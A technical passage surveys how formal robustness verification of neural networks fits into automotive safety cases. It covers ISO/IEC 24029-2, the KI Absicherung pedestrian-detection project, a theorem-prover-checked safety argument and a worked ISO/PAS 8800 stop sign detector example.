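ISO/IEC 24029-2 notes that reachability can express high-level safety properties that go beyond inputs and outputs. If the environment is random, reachability gives a probability of reaching the failure states. Crash-rate requirements need such probabilities, but their accuracy depends on how well the developer has modelled the road, the weather and other drivers.

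### Methods and stages

The standard covers solvers, abstract interpretation (the family that includes interval bounds), reachability analysis for deterministic and non-deterministic environments, and model checking, which explores the possible states of a system. The suitable methods depend on the network's architecture. For networks built from ReLUs and similar functions, the standard describes solvers and several methods based on bounds. A binarized network, whose activations take only two values, can be encoded exactly as a Boolean formula.

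Other architectures are harder to verify. A recurrent network keeps an internal state from one input to the next, which could help a car track a pedestrian over several frames. One approach in the standard is to train a simpler finite-state machine to approximate the recurrent network, then apply model checking to this "shadow model". But a proof about the shadow model applies to the real network only if someone also bounds the difference between the two. ISO/IEC identifies self-attention layers as the hardest part to verify in transformers, the architecture used in large language models and many recent vision systems. The standard describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural network despite problems of scale, which is more optimistic than these examples suggest.

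The last clause is organized by life-cycle stage. For design and development, it deals with identifying the features a network recognizes and checking separability, broadly whether the network keeps its classes apart. For verification and validation, it deals with covering parts of the input domain and measuring the impact of perturbations. Deployment comes next, followed by operation, where the topics are robustness on a domain of operation and changes in robustness. A pedestrian-detection team could use relevance checks on early versions, prove stability separately for day and night before release, and repeat the proofs whenever an update changes the weights.

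### Two teams, one detector

A stability criterion under 24029-2 must define at least the domain, the output values and the property the developer expects to hold. A sensitivity criterion must define the domain and the thresholds. The standard does not supply the values, so users must choose the size of the perturbation, the starting inputs and the share of proofs that counts as a pass. They must also make any connection to an integrity level themselves. No clause is devoted to acceptance thresholds or integrity levels, and the standard's two normative references are general AI standards.

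Suppose two teams assess the same pedestrian detector for an emergency brake that must work at 50 km/h, by day and at dusk. Team A takes 100 daylight test images of people 5 to 15 m away. It allows every pixel value to change by one level out of 255 and proves that the output remains "pedestrian" for 98 of them.

Team B chooses its images based on stopping distance. At 50 km/h, a car that needs half a second to respond and then decelerates at 8 m/s² takes about 19 m to stop, so the team picks 100 images of people 20 to 40 m away. It uses the verifier to check the property as each image is darkened uniformly, covering every brightness level from the original down to 60%. The verifier proves the property for 70 images, finds counterexamples for 20 and reaches no result for 10.

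Both teams have defined a domain, an output and a property, and both have true certificates. Team A has the better figure but much weaker evidence. Detecting a person 15 m away is too late to prevent a collision at this speed, although braking would make the impact less severe. A change of one level is also much smaller than the changes at dusk. A pixel at level 200 falls to 120 when the image darkens to 60%, which is 80 times the change Team A allowed. Team A could not raise its limit to 80 levels, because the neighbourhood would then include images in which each pixel changes independently by up to 80 levels, and many of those would no longer show a recognizable person.

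Team B now knows of 20 cases in which the detector misses a pedestrian at a distance where braking would have helped. Its engineers can retrain the network or exclude dusk from the ODD. Its 70 certificates have gaps too, since they do not cover headlight glare, sensor noise or the uneven shadows of a real evening, but they do address a condition in which the brake has to work.

Some of the wording in 24029-2 favours Team B. The specification of the domain "should be sufficient" for the system to perform its tasks as intended, and a domain without dusk is not sufficient for this brake. But in ISO documents "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so Team A could disregard it and still claim conformity. The standard is stricter about comparisons between networks, which have to use the same task, domain and objective, so nobody could use 98% and 70% to rank two detectors. But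 an assessor who sees only Team A's report has no second figure to compare and would have to question the choice of images directly.

### The companion report and a draft on wider analysis

The first part of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report subtitled "Overview". It surveys ways to assess robustness, including ones that do not involve proof, and 24029-2 refers readers to it for performance metrics. For the pedestrian detector, statistical methods from the first part could estimate how often it misses people in a sample of dusk images, while a proof under 24029-2 could rule out a miss throughout a specified set of darkened images.

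The British standards body, BSI, published a draft of the third part, on statistical methods, in February 2026 as *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026). The draft defines stability as invariant output "under specified perturbations on input". The definition in 24029-2 mentions only changed inputs, so the new wording makes it clearer that somebody has to specify the perturbation.

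ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 is a planned technical specification on analysing AI systems by formal methods, simulation and evaluation. The first final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to a vote between July and September 2025, and in October ISO referred it back to the committee. A second draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2026), reached the formal approval stage on 6 February 2026. Anyone citing the specification in a safety case should first check whether ISO has published it and whether the text has changed.

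The 2025 draft describes formal methods as a complement to testing. Its procedure is similar to that of 24029-2: the developer writes a formal specification, builds an abstract model and runs a verification tool. The draft adds a fourth step, in which the developer monitors the system in real conditions to check whether it still meets the specification. This step matters for cars because, as a camera's lens ages, the camera can start to produce images outside the set covered by the proof.

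The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-2 states that any process for verifying deep neural networks "balances soundness and completeness", and that solver-based methods can be unsound in specific cases. Both statements need care in a safety case, which can rely on an incomplete method but not an unsound one. A developer searching for bugs may accept some unsoundness.

When a solver can neither prove nor disprove a property, the draft also suggests strengthening the condition on the inputs, the condition on the outputs or both, and repeating this until the solver reaches an answer. But a stronger input condition covers fewer inputs. On the braking network, interval bounds prove the property once the developer restricts the second reading to the lower half of its range, but the proof no longer covers the upper half, which branch-and-bound would also check. A team that follows the draft's advice has to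 record each restriction and find other evidence for the excluded inputs.

For cyber-physical systems such as autonomous vehicles, ISO/IEC recommends simulation in addition to conventional validation, partly because simulation can treat the whole system as a black box when some components are unavailable. Verifiers like those 24029-2 describes need the network's weights, which a car maker may not have if it buys the detector from a supplier.

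### Links to the automotive standards

The 2025 draft mentions 24029-2 and ISO 26262 together as documents that recommend formal methods for certain safety-critical systems, but it does not relate one to the other. The current editions of ISO 26262 (2018) and ISO 21448 (2022) predate 24029-2, so neither could build on the published standard. ISO/PAS 8800 is recent enough to do so, and a team working to it should check whether it cites 24029-2 and for what purpose. A citation that only names 24029-2 as a suitable method would leave Team A and Team B with the same freedom as before. To narrow that freedom, an automotive document would have to state how developers derive the domain from the ODD and what share of failed or inconclusive proofs is tolerable at each ASIL.

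In a presentation from its *MLEAP Project* (2023), EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, listed aligning its robustness concepts with ISO/IEC 24029 as part of the work, alongside continuing to evaluate the benefits of formal methods.

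## KI Absicherung: a German industry safety argument for pedestrian detection

A developer with robustness proofs produced under ISO/IEC 24029-2 still has to decide which claim in a safety case those proofs support. From July 2019 to June 2022, a German consortium called KI Absicherung ("AI assurance") worked on a safety argument for one function, pedestrian detection. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), the project had a budget of €41 million, of which the German economics ministry contributed €19.2 million. Volkswagen led the 24 partners, which included Audi, BMW, Opel, Bosch, Continental and ZF. The partners planned to pass their results to the committee for ISO/PAS 8800.

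Schwalbe (2023) writes in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* that the project's vision was to make the safety of AI functions in automated driving "provable". Fraunhofer IKS's *AI assurance* describes the goal as a "stringent, verifiable chain of arguments", which is closer to what ISO 26262 calls a safety case than to a mathematical proof.

The network had to find pedestrians in a single frame from a camera or a lidar. This task is better suited to formal verification than tracking a person over time, but it doesn't cover repeated misses across frames.

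One of the five subprojects generated synthetic street scenes for training and testing, including rare cases. *SynPeDS* (Stauner, Blank and colleagues, 2022) is an example of such data, built for systematic safety analysis of pedestrian detection. It contains camera frames from two kinds of rendering software, some with matching lidar data. Engineers can render the same pedestrian at the same kerb at noon and at dusk, and they know exactly where the person is. However, a network may behave differently on real images.

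### From a weakness to a claim

Blank (2022), in *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI*, summarizes the project's method as identifying an AI function's insufficiencies, making them measurable and mitigating them. Schwalbe sets out the reasoning as a causal chain in which a triggering event, such as snow, combines with a weakness in the network, such as poor generalization. The network then gives a wrong output, the car takes an unsafe action, and a hazard results. The underlying weaknesses are called safety concerns, and Schwalbe's list of them includes brittleness, unreliable confidence values, unrepresentative data and an inadequate description of the ODD.

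*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey by about forty researchers connected to the project, defines a safety mechanism as a method that feasibly addresses a concern. Safety metrics are used to judge how well the mechanism works. For brittleness, the mechanism might be training on images with artificial rain, and the metric might be the share of pedestrians that the network still finds in rainy test images. The claim would be that the detector tolerates rain up to a stated strength. Most mechanisms address only one weakness, so Houben and colleagues expect a complete argument to need many of them.

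A good metric value is not enough to establish the claim. Schwalbe also requires that the method measure what the claim needs, that it be known to work and that engineers apply it correctly. Performance claims also need statistically significant results on representative data. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) has a similar requirement, called concept validity, that an evaluation target the concern it is meant to address. An ℓ∞ certificate offered as evidence about snow would not meet this requirement.

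### Formal verification beside the other methods

Schwalbe sorts the available methods by the stage at which they are used, following *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception in Automotive Applications*, a 2020 paper she wrote with six colleagues. Some methods shape the network during its creation, while others verify it, validate it on long drives or catch its errors in operation. Uncertainty estimates belong to two of these groups, because developers can build a network that outputs them and a monitor in the car can use them to recognize unfamiliar images. Formal verification comes before release, alongside testing and tools for explaining a network's decisions. In her overview, it is used to find counterexamples, the range in which a property is valid, or the reachable set.

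Formal verification was one option among many, and the chapter on verification by Houben and colleagues gives it only a few sentences. They write that for images, local testing around valid samples "is usually more practical than fully formal verification". A pedestrian detector only has to work on real images. These make up a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, most of which look like static, and nobody knows the boundary of that part. If a verifier's input set X is too broad, it will find counterexamples that no camera could produce.

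Houben and colleagues also raise the specification problem that Salay and Czarnecki found in ISO 26262, and add that even partial requirements, such as which perturbations matter, are hard to identify. Their third reason is the amount of computation needed, but this does not clearly favour testing, because their survey also describes automated test generators that run an optimization for each test image and may still never reach their coverage goals.

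These objections apply most strongly to proofs over the whole input space. Houben and colleagues count verification near a test sample as part of "formal testing", and a local robustness proof is this kind of verification.

The survey also mentions that, under specific assumptions, researchers can prove that a network reports low confidence on inputs unlike its training data. This guarantee would help with the images that a local certificate leaves out. However, the method relies on a statistical model that makes strong assumptions about the data and may work poorly for inputs with as many dimensions as an image.

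### What a measurement says about performance

Simon Burton, Lydia Gauerhof and Christian Heinzemann had proposed a way to state requirements for such networks in 2017, in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*. They recommended contracts, like the ones NVIDIA attaches to its SPARK code but for a learned function. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, write the contract as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the trained model M has to satisfy

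A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for every input i

where A contains the assumptions about the input and G the guarantees about the output. This is the same form as a verifier's property. Their example guarantees include detecting pedestrians above a certain size in pixels even when something hides a certain percentage of the body. The numbers remain letters in the paper, so a developer would have to derive them from the needs of the vehicle.

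No realistic detector satisfies such a contract for every input. Burton and colleagues therefore require only that the probability of meeting the guarantees, over inputs that meet the assumptions, exceed a required performance. Nobody can measure that probability directly, so developers measure something else on a sample s and infer the rest:

E(s) > measurement target ⇒ P(G | A) > required performance

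In the simplest case, E(s) is the share of tests passed. The inference marked by the arrow needs an argument, which Burton and colleagues break down into four claims: the sample can reveal the relevant faults, it represents the input domain, the measured value correlates with the real performance, and the result extends to the whole domain, including causes of failure that nobody has thought of.

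A robustness proof can serve as E. For Team A from the previous section, E(s) would be 98%, the share of its 100 images that the verifier certified. The proofs make this number trustworthy, but they do not justify the arrow, because Team A's images and perturbations do not represent the road. However, Burton and colleagues consider test datasets poorly suited to uncovering robustness problems. A proof can therefore provide evidence that ordinary tests do not, if the developer has first listed the perturbations that matter.

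The researchers' own experiment shows how a test set can hide a weakness. They trained a small network, SqueezeNet, on the CityPersons dataset of street photographs, then looked for feature maps (intermediate outputs of the network) that respond to people's lower bodies. On 383 images from Munich, ten selected maps were active for 80 to 85% of the visible lower bodies. When the researchers masked the lower half of each detected pedestrian, this share fell to between 5 and 25%. They had chosen the maps for their response to legs, which partly explains the drop. Still, it suggests that parts of the network depend on a body region that a parked car often hides. A count of missed pedestrians would not reveal this cause. A certificate for small pixel changes around a fully visible person would not reveal it either, because a parked car changes half of the person's image.

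### Rules about heads and feet

Gesina Schwalbe and Martin Schels, both then at Continental, looked for properties closer to human knowledge than pixel distances. Their *Strategies for Safety Goal Decomposition for Neural Networks* (2019) based a general argument on four aspects of a network: representative test cases, robustness, inner representation and logic, and failure detection. Their *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (2020) developed the part about inner logic in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram that breaks a goal into smaller goals until evidence can support each one.

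In the safety argument's diagram, formal verification supports the goal that the network includes domain knowledge, not the goal that it is robust. Including domain knowledge means following rules an expert would expect, such as that a head usually belongs to a pedestrian and that detection does not depend on the colour of a person's clothes. These rules face Salay and Czarnecki's grounding problem, because a verifier needs a number that stands for "head".

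Schwalbe and Schels try to find that number inside the network. A layer's output is a list of values a. They train a list of weights w so that the weighted sum w · a is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The sum acts as an extra output called "head". With several such outputs, engineers can write rules, pass them to an existing solver and retrain the network if the network breaks a rule.

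The paper's experiment tests only whether a concept can be found, not whether a solver can prove a rule. Schwalbe and Schels looked for the digit "3" using a traffic sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy. They scored each attempt by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The best training method reached an IoU of 0.473, where 1 is perfect. A pedestrian's head varies far more than a printed digit, so even a proved rule about heads could rely on an output that often marks the wrong place. Schwalbe's 2023 overview includes a formal rule that a head implies a person, but the rule is tested on new samples rather than proved.

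In a separate survey of safety methods, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) listed powerful solvers and introspection with provable guarantees among the open challenges.

### Proving the argument instead of the network

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) applies formal proof to the safety argument itself. The three worked at Fraunhofer IKS, one of the project's partners, with separate funding from the Bavarian government. They object that earlier GSN arguments, including the one from 2017, have no sound logical connection from the evidence to the goal.

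Cheng and colleagues consider a detector that draws a rectangular box around each pedestrian. Developers usually score such boxes by intersection over union (IoU). Suppose a person's labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of 30 by 100 pixels inside it has an IoU of 3,000/4,000 = 0.75, but leaves a strip of the person uncovered. A predicted box of 80 by 120 pixels around the whole person has an IoU of only 4,000/9,600 ≈ 0.42. If the car's planning software treats everything outside the predicted box as free road, the smaller box is more dangerous despite its higher score. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box.

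They then add a simple program after the network that enlarges every box. To choose how much, they measure how far each predicted box in the training data would have to grow to cover its label. In their illustration, three predictions need their widths multiplied by 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 and their heights by 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0. The program uses the largest value for each dimension, so it multiplies every width by 1.9 and every height by 1.2. The larger boxes are less likely to leave out part of a pedestrian, but a car that treats pedestrians as almost twice as wide as they are may brake for people who are safely on the pavement.

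The first version of the argument has a goal, G1, and two supporting statements, E1 and E2. When Cheng and colleagues translated it into logic, they found that G1 did not follow, and they had to add E3 and E4:

| Statement | Content |
|---|---|
| G1 | For every image in the ODD, the enlarged box covers the pedestrian |
| E1 | Whatever holds for the network on all training images also holds on all images in the ODD |
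| E2 | For every training image, the enlarged box covers the label |
| E3 | For every training image, the label covers the real pedestrian |
| E4 | If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C |

For any training image, the enlarged box covers the label by E2, and the label covers the pedestrian by E3, so the enlarged box covers the pedestrian by E4. E1 extends this result from the training images to the ODD, which gives G1. Cheng and colleagues checked this proof with PVS, an interactive theorem prover.

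E4 is a fact of geometry, but E3 is a safety assumption that was implicit in the informal argument. Someone who labels images in a hurry may draw a box that cuts off an outstretched arm, and the network, the enlargement and every test against the labels would then be consistent with the wrong box. Synthetic data makes E3 easier to defend because the person's position is specified in the rendering software, but it makes E1 harder to defend because the training images are not photographs of the ODD.

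The argument depends mostly on E1, which Cheng and colleagues call extremely strong and say they chose for ease of understanding. Taken literally, E1 implies that every image the car could ever meet in the ODD is a training image. Its formula covers every function that assigns a box to an image, including one that assigns one box to all training images and a different box to all others. For that function, the statement "the assigned box is the first one" is true throughout the training set. By E1 it is then true throughout the ODD, so the ODD can contain only training images. PVS derives consequences from its axioms and does not check whether the axioms are true. Cheng and colleagues plan to replace E1 with weaker claims that developers can measure.

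A verifier has no role in the current argument, because developers can check E2 by running the network on each training image. It could strengthen E2 by proving that the enlarged box covers the label throughout a neighbourhood of each image. That would narrow the gap E1 has to bridge, but only if the neighbourhoods reflected the kinds of variation that occur on the road.

The exercise also shows a problem with numerical confidence. Some researchers assign a degree of belief to each piece of evidence in a GSN diagram and combine these degrees using rules from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. If E1 and E2 each have 100% confidence, the rules can give G1 100% confidence, although G1 does not follow without E3. Cheng and colleagues conclude that such a result is at most an upper bound. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*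 (2022) reports a similar gap in published arguments for learned components, which list kinds of evidence but give no mathematical reason why the evidence is sufficient.

### Later German projects

More recent projects have kept the structured argument and paid more attention to its weak points. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) presents a GSN framework for automated vehicles from the ATLAS-L4 project, based mainly on an earlier framework from the VVMethods project. One addition is a "soundness argument", which examines the methods that developers applied and accounts for uncertainty in the validity of the whole case. This differs from the soundness of a verifier, so a developer with a sound verifier would still need this argument to explain why the proved property was the right one.

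The safe.trAIn project applied similar ideas to driverless regional trains. In a February 2025 presentation, safe.trAIn (2025) noted that rail has no safety standard for AI-based perception and no established tools or processes. Like KI Absicherung, the project organizes its safety argument around a catalogue of weaknesses. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes this approach. The main elements of the argument are adapted development processes, redundancy, an understanding of what causes the network's behaviour, tests on real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. Formal proof of network properties is not a separate element.

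The ADSO project also covers monitoring. Its final report, available from SafeTRANS, a German association for safe transport systems, cites 2025 work on probabilistic networks that monitor an automated driving system while it runs. Such a monitor can respond to a dusk image that no certificate covers, but it is another learned component, so the safety argument also needs evidence about the monitor's errors.

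## ISO/PAS 8800 applied to a stop sign detector

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. The KI Absicherung partners had meant to contribute to it. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full International Standard. This one covers safety-related systems that use AI in series production road vehicles, except mopeds.

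A month later, BSI published a worked example by Richard Hawkins, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (2025), which applies part of the specification to a camera-based stop sign detector. Hawkins works on safety cases for autonomous systems at the University of York and belongs to the BSI committee that mirrors ISO's work on vehicle electronics.

### What PAS 8800 adds to the older standards

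PAS 8800 tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of an AI system. It extends ISO 21448 to address functional insufficiencies, adding a causal model of them and using it to derive safety requirements and risk-reduction measures. It also covers some AI that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance. ISO 21448 doesn't apply to that unit because the unit doesn't need information about the traffic around the car.

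Engineers still do hazard analysis under the older standards. They use ISO 26262 to work out what can happen when a car drives past a stop sign, and how bad it would be. The AI team starts from the resulting safety requirements.

In the introduction to PAS 8800, ISO explains that AI applications vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or product that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. The document focuses instead on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. A developer who has a proof can point to a table in Part 6 of ISO 26262 that recommends formal verification, even if the fit is poor, but under PAS 8800 the developer has to include the proof in the project's own argument and explain why it belongs there.

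Two other points suggest that neural network proofs were not a priority. ISO states that the document focuses on machine learning in general and not on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, but a verifier works on those details. The introduction also names ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, the overview of robustness assessment, as a source of further guidance, but not 24029-2, the standard on formal methods. The sources named are only examples, so the omission does not rule out 24029-2.

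### Where a proof could fit

ISO sells the 172-page document but provides its introduction and table of contents for free. Neither formal verification nor proof appears in the headings, but a method can appear in a table without having its own heading. For several of the clauses most relevant here, only the heading is free. Hawkins and a few research papers describe the content of others.

Clause 8 covers assurance arguments, and clause 8.5.2 is headed "Categories of evidence". A robustness result is hard to categorize because each certificate is a deduction about the trained network, while "98 of 100 test images certified" is a measurement on a sample. A team that files the result under a single category could easily hide one of these two aspects.

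Clause 9 covers how to derive AI safety requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), PAS 8800 recommends deriving them from functional requirements, the safety requirements allocated to the AI system, the definition of the input space, AI safety properties, safety analyses and insufficiencies found in operation. Hawkins adds that each refined requirement must trace back to an allocated requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency. A robustness requirement for fog can trace back to fog as a cause of missed signs. A requirement that the detector tolerate a one-level change in every pixel cannot be traced to any of these unless someone identifies a real disturbance of that size, such as sensor noise.

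The same clause requires developers to tell the vehicle-level team if the AI system meets its requirements in only part of the input space, and to record known insufficiencies and where in that space they occur. Verifiers produce results of this kind. For example, Team B's counterexamples from darkened pedestrian images would belong in the record, and the brightness at which each one appears would help mark the affected part of the input space.

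Clause 12 covers verification and validation. As Hawkins restates it, verification must provide evidence that the AI system conforms to its safety requirements, and confidence that it has no unintended functionality. A proof could contribute to both. But the document separately requires tests of the integrated system and of the AI components that can be tested alone. Test cases must come from an appropriate combination of the methods in ISO 26262 Part 6: analysing requirements, dividing inputs into equivalence classes, checking boundary values and guessing likely errors. A company could therefore add a proof to its tests, but could not use it to replace component testing altogether. Clause 12.5.3, which is about two pages long, is titled "Methods for testing the AI component", so its heading refers to testing rather than verification in general.

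Four annexes also matter. All are informative, which in ISO documents means that they contain no requirements.

Annex B gives an example of an assurance argument. In a draft from August 2024, ISO divides it into an argument pattern for supervised machine learning and a part on assurance claim points, where separate arguments justify confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. The draft has an example of each kind. For a certificate about a foggy stop sign, one such argument could support the evidence by explaining why the verifier is sound, including how it handles rounding. Another could support the assumption by explaining why the modelled fog resembles real fog, which is likely to be much harder.

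Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800 analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning. In the draft, section C.3 tailors Part 6 of ISO 26262 and fills about six of the annex's seven pages. If PAS 8800 grades formal verification of neural networks anywhere, it most likely does so in C.3, so that section is worth reading before citing the document in support of a proof about a neural network.

Annex D of PAS 8800 discusses safety-related properties of AI systems, including explainability, according to *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, 2026). *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists robustness, generalization capability, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness among the model-related properties in PAS 8800. Khlaaf and Ryan had found it unclear which claim a robustness proof would support, and listing robustness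 as a property at least provides one. But the measures that Pavlitska and colleagues report from PAS 8800 are redundancy, data augmentation and robustness testing, not formal proof. A table in their paper wrongly dates PAS 8800 to 2022, so their summary is best checked against the document itself.

Annex F is about identifying software units in systems based on neural networks. The 2018 Swedish workshops did not settle whether a network is a software unit or something larger. The answer determines which of Part 6's method tables applies to the network.

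### From missed signs to three requirements

Hawkins's stop sign detector is part of an automated driving system with several parallel channels of information. Software first prepares each camera image by normalizing the light, removing sensor noise and resizing it. The detector then draws boxes around objects and assigns a sign type to each box. The results go into a database of objects, which the decision component uses to control the car.

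The preparation step can also reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that show camera damage, and a rejection can put the car into a safe state. Hawkins notes that engineers can then make assumptions about the images the network receives. Because the rejection rule is conventional code, engineers can prove that it discards every image below a brightness limit and leave those images out of the verifier's input set X. The rule plays the same role as a precondition in a SPARK contract.

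Hawkins describes the input space in two ways. The semantic input space is the operating environment, written as an ODD specification and used in safety requirements such as one about fog. The syntactic input space is the data format, including image size and resolution, which a verifier needs.

The derivation starts from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which engineers obtain from an analysis in line with ISO 26262. Hawkins does not state this number. Suppose it is one and the car encounters 100 stop signs over that distance. The permissible probability of missing any single sign is then 1%.

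The camera sees each sign in many frames, so one bad frame need not matter. From the frame rate and the decision logic, the system architect works out in how many frames the network has to detect a sign. The distance depends on the car's top speed and its worst braking performance on a bad road. For example, a car at 68 km/h that takes one second to respond and then brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 78 m to stop. The derivation results in three safety requirements:

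| Requirement | Content |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 m |
| SR2 | Avoid detecting a stop sign where none exists, with a limit of 99% per frame |
| SR3 | Detect stop signs within 1.2 m of their true position |

Hawkins does not show the calculation that leads from a probability per sign to 95% of frames. The result depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose the decision component needs a detection in at least 10 of 20 frames. If each frame fails independently with a probability of 5%, the car misses a sign about once in two billion approaches. A network that detects 95 of the 100 signs in every frame and never detects the other five, perhaps because they are faded, is also correct in 95% of frames, but the car then misses five signs in 1,000 miles instead of one. Both networks meet SR1. Clustered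 errors are more realistic than independent ones because successive frames show the same sign under almost the same conditions.

Frames also differ in usefulness, because the car benefits most from detecting the sign early. But a car that brakes evenly to a stop over 80 m spends about 71% of its braking time in the last 40 m, where the sign is large and easy to detect. Those easy frames raise the average that SR1 measures.

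SR2 exists because a car that brakes for a sign that isn't there may cause a rear-end collision. It says that the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", which is ambiguous. It most likely means that more than 99% of frames without a sign must be free of false detections, but it could also mean that the network must never report a nonexistent sign with a confidence above 99%. A verifier can check a confidence limit over a set of images, whereas the likelier reading sets a limit on how often false detections occur. That reading is also lenient. At ten frames per second and an average speed of 50 km/h, 1,000 miles produce more than 1.1 million frames, so a 1% error rate would mean over 11,000 frames with false detections. The rest of the system has to filter out nearly all of these, for example by comparing detections with a map.

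Of the requirements, SR3 looks most like a property that a verifier would check, because it bounds an output and contains no percentage. But the bound is in metres and the network outputs boxes in pixels, so whether the bound is met also depends on the part of the system that converts boxes into positions.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already used the older standards to derive error rates for the AI component from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. According to the framework, no such derivation exists for Level 3 systems, which drive the car under certain conditions and ask a human to take over when necessary. Hawkins's example describes the steps of a derivation but omits the figures a reader would need to check it.

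### From three requirements to average precision

Developers still have to turn the requirements into something they can measure on the network. Hawkins combines all three in a single score, mean average precision. To calculate it, developers take one type of sign at a time, rank the detections by the network's confidence, and lower the acceptance threshold step by step. At each step they record the precision, which is the share of accepted detections that are correct, and the recall, which is the share of real signs found. A detection counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled box is high enough. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas over the sign types.

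The first machine learning requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Hawkins points out that developers have to justify this threshold, and doing so would take work. A detector that finds 92% of the stop signs in its test images and never makes a false detection has an average precision of 0.92, so it passes MLR1. But if the test images are typical of the frames in SR1, it misses the stop sign in 8% of them and fails SR1.

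For position, Hawkins proposes to show that an IoU that violates the average precision requirement also violates the 1.2 m limit. This would show that a network meeting SR3 also meets the IoU condition, but the safety case needs the converse, that a network meeting the IoU condition also meets SR3.

A small calculation shows why the direction matters. Suppose the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and the system estimates distance from the width of the box. A sign 0.75 m wide at a distance of 80 m then covers 0.75 × 1,000/80 ≈ 9.4 pixels. If the predicted box is one pixel too narrow and otherwise correct, its IoU is 8.4/9.4 ≈ 0.89, which is a good score. But the estimated distance is 750/8.4 ≈ 90 m, so the system places the sign about 10 m too far away. A system that gets the distance from lidar or a map would do much better with the same box. A proof about boxes can therefore support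 SR3 only together with an argument about how the system estimates distance.

MLR2 is the robustness requirement. The network has to keep the average precision of MLR1 under variations of six features:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
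| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Each of these features comes from the ODD or from a known weakness of the network, unlike a distance ε. Hawkins also requires data for every viable combination of features. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some may not be viable. With 43 types of sign in the dataset, this makes more than 74,000 cases, but the dataset contains only about 52,000 images. The images came from German roads and too few showed heavy rain, so the developers in the example fill the gaps with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain.

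A mathematical model of fog can give a verifier an explicit set X with one adjustable quantity, the density, and a proof can cover all densities between "low" and "medium". Rain drawn by a generative model has no comparable formula, so a verifier would have to include the generative model in its analysis, and the proof would be about whatever that model has learned to draw as rain.

The labels also need supporting evidence. Hawkins requires each labelled box to contain the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. Cheng and colleagues had to add almost the same assumption, E3, to make their argument about pedestrians valid. Hawkins supports this requirement by training the people who label the images and checking a random sample of their boxes, so the evidence for this step is statistical.

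### One mention of formal verification

The developers in the example train many versions of YOLO, starting from weights previously used in an autonomous truck. They discard the versions that fail MLR1 or MLR2 on internal test data, then choose the one with the best trade-off between missed and false detections. People not involved in development create a separate verification dataset, with extra images at the extremes of each feature and of combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

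Fog is especially difficult for this car's camera, so Hawkins wants to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The developers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to find the level at which the network stops meeting its requirements. They do this with DeepCert, a method that Hawkins says "provides test and formal verification evidence". The selected model keeps the required average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

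Formal verification appears only here in the text, where it supports MLR2 for fog alone. SR1, SR2 and SR3 get no direct proof. Hawkins also does not say what DeepCert proved. A verifier could show that the network's output for one image stays correct at every haze level in a range. Average precision describes a whole set of images, and developers can estimate it at each haze level by running the network, so the reported figure could be entirely a test result. The paper that introduced DeepCert describes it in its title as a method for image classifiers, but YOLO also outputs boxes, which makes a proof harder. Until someone states the proved property, a safety case should treat the 0.9 figure as test evidence.

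It is also unclear whether the result satisfies MLR2. Hawkins does not explain how a haze level of 0.5 relates to the four fog levels in the requirement, or to metres of visibility. If "high" fog is denser than that, the network does not meet the requirement. He also gives no figure for human drivers. The result is still useful as a limit, because PAS 8800 requires developers to report where the AI system stops meeting its requirements. Hawkins says the requirements may be renegotiated in light of the findings, for example to limit operation to a certain level of fog. A proof that the network tolerates every haze level below that limit would then have a clear purpose, but it is unclear whether such proofs for single images can be combined to demonstrate SR1's 95%.

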